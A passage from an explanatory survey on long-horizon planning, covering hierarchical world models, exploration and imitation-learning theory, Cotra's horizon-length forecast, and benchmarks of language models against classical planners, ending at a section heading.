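If a model predicts 20 steps ahead at once, a long plan needs fewer predictions, so errors have fewer chances to accumulate. H-JEPA learns a stack of models that predict over increasingly long spans. Each prediction at the lowest level covers five steps of the simulated world, and the span doubles with each level, reaching 20 steps at the third. A route of about 80 steps takes 16 predictions at the lowest level and four at the third.

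The top level plans towards the final goal, and its first predicted state becomes a subgoal for the level below. The lowest level turns the nearest subgoal into motor commands, and the program replans everything after ten steps.

Long jumps are feasible because the higher levels drop details they cannot predict. In Visual AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. Its legs swing back and forth many times while its position changes slowly. Zhang and colleagues could recover the robot's position accurately from every level, but its posture became harder to recover at higher levels.

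On 50 AntMaze tasks, a flat planner called LeWM reached the goal 18% of the time and the three-level hierarchy 73%, averaged over three training runs. The hierarchy also used less computation. It both divides the task in time and measures distance to the goal with a more abstract description, and Zhang and colleagues tested each of these changes alone.

To isolate the effect of the distance measure, they kept the flat planner and its low-level predictions but measured the distance from predicted states to the goal using the descriptions from higher levels. The best versions succeeded on 22% to 31% of tasks, depending on how many levels the model had. The low-level distance was almost the same everywhere except close to the goal, so it gave the planner little guidance elsewhere. The more abstract distances rose smoothly along the corridors.

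To isolate the effect of dividing time, they built a hierarchy in which every level uses the same detailed description. This version beat the flat planner in all four simulated environments. On AntMaze, the full three-level hierarchy succeeded 73% of the time, nearly twice as often as this version, so dividing time alone yielded somewhat under 40%. The abstract distance alone, in the three-level model, yielded 22%. Reaching 73% therefore depended on both the division of time and the abstract distance.

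Dividing time also makes progress easier to measure. Even on an expert's successful route, the distance to a far goal often stops falling or increases, for example when the path goes around a wall. The distance to the next subgoal fell much more steadily.

The advantage depended on the task. In a navigation task with four rooms, success rose from 41% for the flat planner to 96% with three levels. In Push-T, where the program pushes a T-shaped block into position, success was 40% for the flat planner, 45% with two levels, 17% with three and under 1% with four. A shortage of long recordings probably caused the drop. A four-level model needs clips of at least 121 steps, and the Push-T recordings average 125, so it had only 14% as many training clips as the flat model.

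The kind of recording also mattered. In a separate AntMaze experiment with two levels, success was 67% when the lower level learned from random exploration and the upper level from purposeful walking, but 2% when the data were swapped. For real robots, Zhang and colleagues have only compared planned movements with recordings of human operators, and no robot has carried out the plans.

### An independent test of one-step accuracy

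Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found that choosing the model that best predicts the next step can select a bad planner. He rebuilt LeWM, H-JEPA's flat baseline, and tested it in a simple world where a dot moves between two rooms through a door. He compared an early version of his rebuild, which had faulty data processing, with his corrected version and the network released by LeWM's developers. An error of 1 in the table means that the model predicts no better than assuming that nothing moves. Near goals were 25 frames ahead in a recording, and far goals were 100 frames ahead.

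| One-step error | Near goals reached in 50 steps | Far goals reached in 50 steps | Far goals reached in 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.829 (early version) | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| 0.410 (released network) | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.116 (corrected version) | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | 18% | 0% | 2% |

More accurate models succeeded more often at near goals, but the least accurate model was by far the best at far ones. With the other two, the dot kept overshooting, and after 50 steps it was farther from the goal on average than if it had moved randomly. Singh suggests that a more accurate model may push the planner towards extreme actions, but he did not test this.

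The length of the history could also explain the result, since both of the more accurate models used three frames and the early version used one. Each figure also comes from 50 attempts with a single training run. But the result does not conflict with the simulation lemma, because the lemma concerns the largest error in any state, while Singh measured the average error over recorded frames. A planner can easily choose actions that lead away from those frames.

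Singh kept the same 50 episodes and changed only how the goals were constructed, and the released network's success rate fell from 84% to 8%. The drop is a reason to be careful with headline success rates, though the test covers only the flat planner.

### Generating the whole plan at once

The diffusion models from the section on subgoals produce all the states and actions of a plan together instead of predicting them step by step. This reduces accumulated error, but a plausible-looking plan may still miss the goal. In *Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion*, Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025) measured how success and planning time change with maze size, on routes of up to 1,000 steps.

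| Planner | Medium maze | Large maze | Giant maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser (no search) | 58%, 6.6 s | 44%, 6.5 s | 0%, 6.4 s |
| Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion | 100%, 59 s | 98%, 175 s | 100%, 264 s |
| Fast version | 100%, 3.6 s | 80%, 4.1 s | 100%, 2.4 s |

Diffuser's planning time hardly changed with the size of the maze, but its success fell to zero. Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion, an earlier method from the same group, divides the plan into segments and searches over ways of generating each one, such as steering it towards the goal or leaving it free. With *N* choices per segment, *s* segments and a cost of *C* for each, the worst-case cost is of order

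$$N^s \cdot C.$$

Two choices for each of 20 segments allow about a million combinations. The fast version trains on recordings that keep only one of every few states, so a plan needs fewer segments. If it keeps one in five, the 20 segments become four and the million combinations become 16. A separate controller fills in the movements between the remaining states. The fast version also works on many branches at once, which takes less time but does not reduce the work per branch.

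Yoon and colleagues attribute the lower success in the large maze to the thinned-out recordings, which left too few examples of some starting positions. Skipping more states saves more time, until the gaps become too wide for the controller. Longer sequences of object handling remained difficult even with replanning. When a robot arm had to move cubes into place, the fast version completed all of the tasks with one cube, 77% of those with two and 50% of those with three.

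## How does the experience needed for learning grow with the horizon?

The planners in the previous section learned their world models from existing recordings. Without recordings, a learner has to try actions to find out what they do. The number of attempts it needs depends on how it explores and how much it learns from each attempt.

### Random and directed exploration

The standard example is the *combination lock*, a task with *H* steps and a reward only at the end. In the version from *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), each step offers two actions, one leading to the next step and the other to a dead end. The learner does not know which is which.

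A learner that acts at random succeeds with probability $2^{-H}$, so it needs about $2^H$ attempts on average to succeed once, or about a million attempts for 20 steps and $10^{15}$ for 50. Every attempt before the first success earns zero, so until then the learner can't tell from the rewards which actions are better.

A directed learner also records where each action led. It returns to the furthest point it has reached and tries a new action there. If that action leads to a dead end, the other one must be right. Each failed attempt therefore reveals the right action for one step, and a 20-step lock takes at most 21 attempts. This works only because the learner can tell a dead end from progress, which the thief at the silent six-digit lock could not do.

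R-MAX is a general method of this kind, which assumes that any action it knows too little about leads to the highest possible reward. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, give its limit for tasks without chance as

$$\text{states} \times \text{actions} \times \text{horizon}$$

steps of experience. For the 20-step lock, with 22 states, that is 880 steps, or 44 attempts. They also prove that for any learner there is some task that takes about $H \cdot A^H/2$ steps, where *A* is the number of actions. The two results are compatible because a task can have a different state for every sequence of actions, and then the number of states is itself exponential.

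Many widely used learning programs explore more or less at random. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested several on a harder lock that also gives small misleading rewards for wrong actions. Two standard programs, A2C and PPO, failed on every lock longer than three steps, even with 10 million attempts. When given a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, they could solve locks up to 25 steps long. HOMER, a program designed for directed exploration, solved every length tested.

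*PC-PG* (2020) reports a similar result for a pair of locks with ten actions per step, where a learner has to reach the end of both to be sure of finding the larger reward. PPO succeeded when the locks were two steps long but failed at every longer length, because the misleading rewards led it into the dead ends. The directed program succeeded at every length.

According to *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018), taking the action that seems best most of the time and a random one otherwise is no better than random exploration on such locks, and probably worse, because the actions that seem best keep undoing the learner's progress.

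### Is a long horizon harder in itself?

Even with good exploration, learning a 1,000-step task might inherently take more attempts than learning a one-step task. To compare them fairly, theorists scale the rewards so that the total for one attempt lies between 0 and 1. Otherwise the longer task would look harder just because its total reward could be larger.

Jiang and Agarwal raised the question in *Open Problem* (2018). The best results at the time showed almost no dependence on the horizon, but Jiang and Agarwal suspected that technical assumptions were hiding the dependence. One common assumption was that no single step could earn a reward of more than 1/*H*. A combination lock violates this assumption because its last step earns the entire reward. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that dropping the assumption added factors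 of *H* to the older results.

Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that without this assumption, finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best would take at least on the order of

$$\frac{S A H}{\varepsilon^2}$$

attempts, where *S* is the number of states. A task with only one decision takes about $SA/\varepsilon^2$.

Ruosong Wang and colleagues disproved the conjecture in 2020. Their method needs a number of attempts that grows only with a power of the logarithm of *H*, but its running time is exponential. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, then found an efficient method that needs about

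$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{S^2A}{\varepsilon}$$

attempts, leaving out constants and logarithms. For a task with 100 states, four actions, 1,000 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this comes to 8 million attempts, while the conjecture implied at least 4 billion.

The experience needed barely depends on the horizon because uncertainty about the total reward cannot keep growing with the number of steps. If the total always lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, whether the task has 10 steps or 10,000. A task can have many uncertain steps, but most of them can then have only a small effect on the total. A central part of the proof limits the sum of the variances contributed by each step over a whole attempt.

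Known methods can remove even the logarithm, but their bounds grow faster with the number of states. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence* removed it with a bound on the number of attempts that grows exponentially with *S*. Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, reduced this to about $S^9A^3/\varepsilon^2$. In the 100-state example that is more than $10^{23}$ attempts, so the improvement is of theoretical interest only.

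These results make several assumptions that a long real task may not meet:

- The learner can always see which state it is in and can start again after each attempt.
- Actions have the same effects at every step. If the effects can differ from step to step, the number of attempts grows by a factor of about *H*.
- The number of states is small and does not increase with the horizon. A combination lock has *H* + 2 states, so a longer one still takes more attempts. The wedding trip's 30 yes-or-no facts allow a billion states, which makes the guarantee useless.

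The results also measure experience in attempts, and each attempt takes *H* steps, so the total number of actions still grows at least in proportion to the horizon.

### Why many long tasks are easier than a lock

Random exploration works much better in practice than the combination lock suggests. To find out why, Laidlaw and colleagues worked out every state and transition in 155 tasks from Atari games, other video games and small grid worlds. The tasks had horizons of 10 to 200 steps and no randomness.

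In 104 of the 155 tasks, a player could act optimally by choosing at each step the action that would give the best average score if all later actions were random. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of these tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51.

Suppose the 20-step lock is changed so that, at the end of each attempt, the learner receives one point for every correct action before its first mistake. An attempt then scores at least one point if its first action is right and zero otherwise. The learner can find the right first action by trying each action once and acting randomly afterwards, then do the same for each later step. This takes 40 attempts, compared with about a million for random exploration of the original lock. Since the reward arrives only at the end in both versions, the original's difficulty comes from the lack of partial credit rather than the delay.

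Laidlaw and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called the *effective horizon* (unrelated to the discount-based quantity of the same name in the previous section). Their simple learning program tries every sequence of *k* actions from the current state, follows each with random actions to the end, and repeats this *m* times per sequence. It then keeps the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. Over the whole task it needs

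$$H^2 A^k m = H^2 A^{H_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad H_{\text{eff}} = k + \log_A m$$

steps of experience. The effective horizon is the lowest $H_{\text{eff}}$ at which the program finds an optimal policy at least half the time. It is close to *H* for the original lock and very small for the one with partial credit.

For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2, so the requirement is no more than about 180 million steps. The worst case for a 50-step task with three actions is $10^{25}$ steps. PPO and another common program, DQN, needed fewer than 1.5 million.

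Across the tasks that PPO solved, the experience it needed had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the estimate from the effective horizon and 0.24 with the worst-case formula. For DQN the figures were 0.74 and 0.15. The effective horizon was worse at predicting how much adding intermediate rewards would help, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

The effective horizon is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them, because calculating it exactly requires a complete table of the task. It also does not account for *generalisation*, a learner's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it only on tasks with no randomness.

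### Learning from an expert

A learner can avoid most exploration by copying an expert. In *behaviour cloning*, a program trains on recordings of an expert to predict the expert's action in each situation.

The risk is that a mistake takes the learner somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to follow and may make more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that if the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert encounters, it can make up to

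$$T^2\varepsilon$$

mistakes over a task of *T* steps. At an error rate of 0.1%, that is up to 10 mistakes in 100 steps and up to 40 in 200 steps. The growth is quadratic for the same reason as with an inaccurate world model: one mistake can affect every later step.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced a remedy called DAgger. The learner trains on the expert's recordings and then attempts the task. The expert marks the correct action in every situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the examples collected so far. After several rounds, the training data include the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to.

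If the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in these situations, the extra cost is at most

$$u\,T\,\varepsilon,$$

where *u* is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A driver who drifts towards the kerb can steer back within a few steps, so *u* is small and the cost grows linearly with *T*. If the car goes off a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros., but it needs an expert who is available throughout training.

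*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that learning from recordings alone is less of a disadvantage on long tasks than this comparison had suggested for more than a decade. The paper analyses cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises a learner heavily for giving the expert's action a low probability. Most modern language models are also trained with this loss.

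Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner chooses among $|\Pi|$ possible policies, one of which is the expert's. After *n* recorded runs, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner falls short of the expert by no more than

$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where *R* is the highest possible total reward. The horizon does not appear. With a million possible policies, 1,000 recordings and a total reward of at most 1, the shortfall is at most 0.14 at 95% confidence, whether the task has 20 steps or 20,000. If every step can earn a full point, then *R* equals *H* and the shortfall grows linearly.

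The proof counts the runs in which the learner departs from the expert at least once. Until the first departure both visit the same states, so the chance of a departure is the same whether the learner or the expert is acting. The older calculation starts from the error rate per step, which doesn't show how the errors are spread across runs. An error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps could mean one error in 10% of runs, or errors at every step in 0.1% of runs. The older bound has to allow for the first case, which ruins far more runs if one error is enough to ruin a run.

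The new bound also requires the learner to use largely the same rule at every step, as a single neural network does. If each step has a separate rule, the learner has more to learn on a longer task, and quadratic growth returns when every step is rewarded. Quadratic growth can also return when the expert acts partly at random, and in the worst case even an expert who corrects the learner cannot prevent it. Foster and colleagues accept that corrections probably help in practice, for example when no available policy matches the expert exactly.

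The experiments mostly agree with the theory. With rewards scaled to the same total, agents trained to imitate an expert on a simulated walking task did equally well at every horizon tested, and on an Atari game they did slightly better at longer ones. Results for text generation were largely independent of length but less clear-cut.

### More data or a shorter horizon

*Offline reinforcement learning* also uses recordings, but tries to find a better policy than the one that produced them. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Park, Frans and colleagues tested whether enough data could make this work on long tasks. They generated up to a billion steps of data for each of four simulated robot tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. The tasks included rearranging eight cubes and steering a humanoid robot through a giant maze.

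None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the cubes. Enlarging the neural network by up to 35 times, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem. The same methods solved versions with fewer objects using data collected in the same way, so poor data coverage was probably not the cause of the failures.

Park and colleagues blame the way most of these methods estimate the value of a state. In *temporal-difference learning*, the program adjusts its estimate for one state to match the reward it receives plus its estimate for the next state. An error in the later estimate therefore carries over into the earlier one, and errors accumulate along the chain of states.

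One experiment compared a program that updated from one step ahead with one that updated from 64 steps ahead. The task was a combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states, where a wrong action sends the learner back to the start. Both programs learned from recorded data that covered every part of the lock, so they did not need to explore. As the lock got longer, performance fell faster for the one-step program. On the longest lock, 64-step updates shorten the chain of updates from about 4,096 to 64.

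Looking further ahead in each update also helped on the robot tasks. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, also chooses subgoals, which shortens the sequence of decisions that each part of the policy has to learn. It generally gave the best results as the amount of data increased, using networks of the original size. Park and colleagues did not test methods that learn a world model.

However, a shorter horizon can discard information. A 64-step update adds up the rewards from 64 recorded steps, so bad decisions in those steps can make a state look worse than it is. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies three ways that shortening the horizon can make it impossible to determine the best policy. It leaves open for which tasks and datasets shortening the horizon is safe.

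### One reward for many decisions

Language-model agents often train on a single reward at the end of a task, such as whether a program passes its tests. The simplest training methods make every action in a successful run more likely, including the useless ones. Working out which actions contributed to the result is the *credit assignment* problem. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, whether the run had five actions or 500.

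*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for this problem, says that the noise in training depends on how the actions are related, which runs the agent produces, and what score the training method compares each run with, as well as the number of steps. It therefore warns against assuming that each added step increases the noise by a fixed amount. The survey also describes an experiment in which agents with rare feedback settled into repetitive, safe behaviour, but treats this as an example of what can go wrong, not a general law.

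The usual response is to give feedback on intermediate steps as well. This resembles the lock with partial credit, provided that the feedback reflects actual progress. Chen and colleagues warn that if the signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them mismeasure progress in the same way, the evaluation will not reveal the mistake.

Another possibility is to train on short tasks and rely on the learner to generalise to long ones. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines this as a policy becoming better at reaching distant goals after training to reach nearby ones. To the extent that this works, a learner needs less experience of long tasks.

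### Cotra's horizon length

How far short feedback can substitute for long tasks became important in forecasting AI progress. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a draft report estimating how much computation it would take to train an AI system able to transform the economy. One of its main parameters was the *effective horizon length*, a third use of a similar name. It is the amount of experience a system must process, on average, to tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. In simplified form, the estimate was

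$$\text{training computation} = \text{samples} \times \text{horizon length} \times \text{computation per second of experience}.$$

Predicting the next word gives feedback almost immediately, while learning to run a company might require months of experience before the results are clear. Cotra considered three ranges for the length of experience needed before feedback, with midpoints on a logarithmic scale of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. Each step up multiplies the computation needed for training by 1,000, so the choice of range could shift Cotra's forecast by decades.

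In a 2022 update, Cotra gave more weight to short horizons and moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040. She attributed the changes mostly to further thought and discussion, and less to events. Later discussion of why the original forecast was too slow has focused on a different parameter, how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed.

Results since then count against a strict reading of the horizon parameter. Language models get most of their initial training from predicting the next token, yet Chen and colleagues note that the length of task the models can complete has grown roughly exponentially. Developers now also train models on the outcomes of longer tasks, so this growth doesn't show that feedback from long tasks is unnecessary. Training computation has also grown exponentially, so we can't tell from the trend alone how much computation each increase in task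 length required.

The theory supports Cotra's linear rule only in favourable cases. When the number of attempts needed barely depends on the horizon, as in Zhang, Ji and Du's result, total experience grows in proportion to the length of each attempt. On a task like the original combination lock, random exploration would need an amount of experience that grows exponentially with the horizon. If skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, the requirement could grow more slowly than the rule predicts.

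## Can language models find long plans?

A language model has no built-in search algorithm. It writes one token at a time, so it has to find a plan either in the text it writes or with a program that it writes or calls. The computation needed to find a long plan depends heavily on which of these it uses.

### Recalling, searching and delegating

Planning takes the least computation when a model can recall a known procedure. Many textbooks explain how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, and a model trained on them can write out the moves without considering alternatives. If each move takes ten tokens, a plan of *d* moves takes about 10*d* tokens. The model can also write the procedure as a short program, whose length hardly depends on the number of moves.

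When a model has no known procedure to follow, it can search for a plan in its written reasoning. *Reasoning models* write out intermediate work before they answer, where they can try a move, work out the resulting state and go back if the move doesn't lead to a solution. *Tree of Thoughts* makes this search explicit by having the model generate several partial solutions, evaluate them and backtrack from the poor ones. Chen and colleagues treat it as the reference point for later methods of this kind.

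Searching in text uses many tokens. At ten tokens per move, a model can try 6,400 moves in 64,000 tokens. That is enough to try every sequence of up to 11 steps with two options at each step, or up to three steps with ten options. To find longer plans, the model must already be good at predicting which moves are worth trying.

A model can also translate the task into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes facts, actions and goals much as STRIPS does, and leave the search to an ordinary planner. The translation gets longer with the number of objects and facts, but not with the number of steps in the plan. The planner's search can still grow exponentially. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six models goals that video-game testers had written in informal language. Each model translated more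 than 92% of them correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%.

If the translation is wrong, the planner solves the wrong problem. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a partial safeguard. A validator checks the PDDL, the Fast Downward planner tries to solve it, and the model can use their feedback to repair it over up to five rounds. This can catch a description that is malformed or has no solution, but a valid description of a different task can still pass.

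Finally, a model can write part of the planner, such as Drexler and colleagues' rules for Gripper and Sokoban, or a coded heuristic. The search program can then use the code at every state without calling the model again, however long the plan is. The search may still expand more nodes as the plan gets longer.

### Early tests with short plans

The commonly used PlanBench tests date from 2023. Their block-stacking tasks have at most five blocks and can all be solved in 16 steps or fewer, according to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). Language models from around 2023 could not reliably solve even simple planning tasks, and they failed almost completely when researchers replaced meaningful names in the task description with random strings.

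The first reasoning models did somewhat better. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10–12% of Sokoban puzzles by itself and about 43% with an external planner.

### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of increasing size: the Tower of Hanoi, block stacking, Checkers Jumping and River Crossing. In Checkers Jumping, red and blue counters in a line have to swap places. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and most models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

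Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero on large enough puzzles, though reasoning models did better than ordinary versions of the same models on medium-sized ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five discs, which takes 31 moves, and models began to fail at eight discs, which takes 255. But Claude failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and typically went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training.

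The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached the point of collapse, even though most of their token allowance was unused. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this as a fundamental limit on how far the models' reasoning can scale.

The collapse looks sudden partly because the puzzles' solution lengths grow at different rates. Each extra disc doubles the length of the Tower of Hanoi solution, while Checkers Jumping with *n* counters of each colour takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves, so going from seven to eight of each colour raises the number only from 63 to 80. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) works out that the number of moves in block stacking grows only in proportion to the number of blocks.

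Lawsen (2025), who credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the failures mainly reflect the design of the tests. His clearest objection is that Shojaee and colleagues marked models as failing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the rule that *N* pairs can cross in a boat for *k* people only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. By this rule, three pairs can cross in a boat for two, so this objection does not explain the failure at 11 moves.

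Lawsen also argues that long answers exceed what the models can write or tend to write. At his estimate of ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for about 12 discs. However, most models failed before nine discs, which would take about 5,000 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that they failed well below the limit. He suggests that the models cut their answers short, and cites an output in which the stated reason for stopping was to avoid making the list too long. Stopping early explains incomplete lists better than it explains wrong moves.

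Lawsen tested whether the models knew the method by asking several of them for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs. They answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, whereas writing out all 32,767 moves would take about 330,000. He ran too few trials for firm statistics, but the result is believable because the program is a standard exercise. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence that models can find a plan they have not seen before.

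The original Tower of Hanoi results are also weak evidence about finding plans. The models failed at about the same puzzle size even when the prompt contained the procedure, which suggests that they had trouble carrying it out. In block stacking, the models were told to find the shortest plan, which is NP-hard, but any valid plan counted as correct. Lawsen points out that a model following this instruction would have attempted a much harder problem than the one scored.

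### One box in a corridor

In their own experiment, published in January 2026, Monti and colleagues simplified Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other, and one box in between. The solution is to keep moving in the same direction until the box reaches the goal. The 80 maps had corridors 5 to 100 squares long, each pointing in one of four directions. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B tried each map eight times, and an answer counted only if every move was right.

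Accuracy fell steeply when the solution took more than about 25 to 30 moves. A large number of options can't explain these failures, because the corridor offers almost none. Monti and colleagues attribute them mainly to miscounting, since the model has to count a long row of identical symbols and then write the right number of moves. Some answers put the player on the goal square, which would mean walking through the box. On longer corridors, the models often repeated the same piece of reasoning until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Unlike Shojaee and colleagues, Monti and colleagues found that the models kept writing more as the task got harder.

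An external planner improved GPT-5-mini's average accuracy only modestly, though accuracy declined more gradually as corridors got longer. The model received a correct PDDL description of the possible actions and only had to describe the map. Syntax errors occurred 7 times in 320 runs. More often, the model wrote a valid description with the wrong dimensions, so the planner correctly solved a different corridor. Results were worse for vertical corridors, possibly because their text maps have a line break after every square.

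These models began to miscount at roughly 25 moves on these maps, which is weak evidence of how long a plan a language model can find. Monti and colleagues describe the corridors as mainly a sanity check and say the results may not carry over to richer problems.

### Frontier models against classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues tested much harder problems and got much better results. They first posted their study in November 2025, and a 2026 revision includes Gemini 3.1 Pro. They created 45 new tasks in each of eight problem types from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including block stacking with up to 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files and had one attempt to write a complete plan without tools. A separate program checked the plans, and any valid plan counted, however long. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

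The disguised tasks in the table are the same problems with every name replaced by a random string. This makes no difference to a classical planner.

| System | Year | Standard tasks solved, of 360 | Disguised tasks solved, of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (classical) | 2010 | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical) | 2023 | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 2023 | 234 | 234 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 157 | 93 |
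| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, solved 20 standard tasks and no disguised ones. Four months later, GPT-5 solved 205 standard tasks, about ten times as many.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best classical planner is too small to show that it is the better planner. With one attempt per task, chance can easily shift the totals by several tasks. For example, Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 block-stacking tasks with disguised names but only 35 with the original names, which should have been easier.

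Results also varied widely between problem types. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu 44 to 23 at making and serving sandwiches and 45 to 30 at collecting spanners to tighten nuts. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats. But Gemini lost 16 to 31 at coordinating planetary rovers, 15 to 22 at Sokoban, and 36 to 45 at lift control, even though a simple routine would also work for lift control.

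Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729 steps for the lift problem, so length alone does not stop these models. But a long plan can require little search. In block stacking, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the simple method from Bylander's analysis, which starts by putting every block on the table. Sokoban is a better test of how well the models search because a wrong push can be impossible to undo, and classical planners still outperform the models on it.

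Familiarity with the problems does not seem to explain the results on disguised tasks. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the original problem for four of the eight problem types, including Sokoban, and never for the other four. In each group, it solved seven fewer disguised tasks than standard ones. It wrote much more reasoning when the names were missing, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536 tokens.

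The classical planners run on one processor core and typically solve a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory. They also have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan, because a language model cannot guarantee that its plan is the shortest. In another 2025 paper, *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, the same three researchers had language models write heuristics in Python and left the search itself to an ordinary program.

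### Is step-by-step reasoning greedy?

An agent does not have to write its whole plan in advance. It can choose one action, observe the result and then choose the next. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, published in early 2026, argues that this leads agents into early commitments they can't reverse. It models an agent's reasoning as a score $\hat u(s,a)$ for each action *a* in the current state *s*, and assumes that the agent always takes the action with the highest score:

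$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat u(s,a).$$

For example, a traveller who scores flights only by price may land after the last bus and miss a wedding. The loss can be arbitrarily large because it depends on the value of the wedding, not on the flight scores.

*Beam search*, which keeps several partial plans instead of one, does not solve this problem. If it keeps the ten highest-scoring plans, ten plans with cheap late flights are enough to eliminate the right one. Checking one step beyond the booking would reveal that the bus has gone. But Hassoon and Dredze's theorem about chains of instruments also applies here, so for any fixed lookahead, some task needs more.

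The experiments use questions that an agent answers by following links in a network of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The agent receives a part of the network that always contains the answer. Some first steps are traps, which score well but lead away from the answer. The remedy, FLARE, uses Monte Carlo tree search. A language model proposes a few actions, the program simulates what follows each one, for three steps by default, and a language model compares the resulting paths. The agent takes the first action of the best path and searches again.

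| Method | Fell into a trap at the first step | Recovered after the first error | Accuracy on the hardest question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 55.6% | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The accuracy figures are averages over four models, from LLaMA 8B to GPT-4o, and two agent designs. The methods did equally well when the experimenters forced a correct first action, and all failed when they forced a trap as the first action, which is good evidence that the first choice caused most of the difference between the methods. With one of the agent designs, LLaMA 8B scored 73.9% with FLARE, while the much larger GPT-4o scored 68.6% without it.

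In an efficiency test, FLARE used about 21,000 tokens. A version without the limit on proposed actions needed 61,000 to match its accuracy. Step-by-step selection used far fewer tokens but hardly improved with a larger budget.

The theorem is less general than the paper's title suggests, because it defines reasoning as greedy. A reasoning model can consider the bus timetable in its text before it chooses a flight, so its choice can take later steps into account. Even a greedy choice works well if the score accurately estimates everything that follows, as with the nearly perfect heuristic for Gripper. The proof excludes this case by choosing, for a given score, an environment where that score is inaccurate.

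Training can also teach an agent to consider consequences. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, close to FLARE's 77.8%. A standard step-by-step agent without such training succeeded 61.3% of the time. The experiments therefore show a weakness in older models that choose one step at a time, but they don't show that written reasoning can never amount to planning.

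### Full plans with replanning on demand

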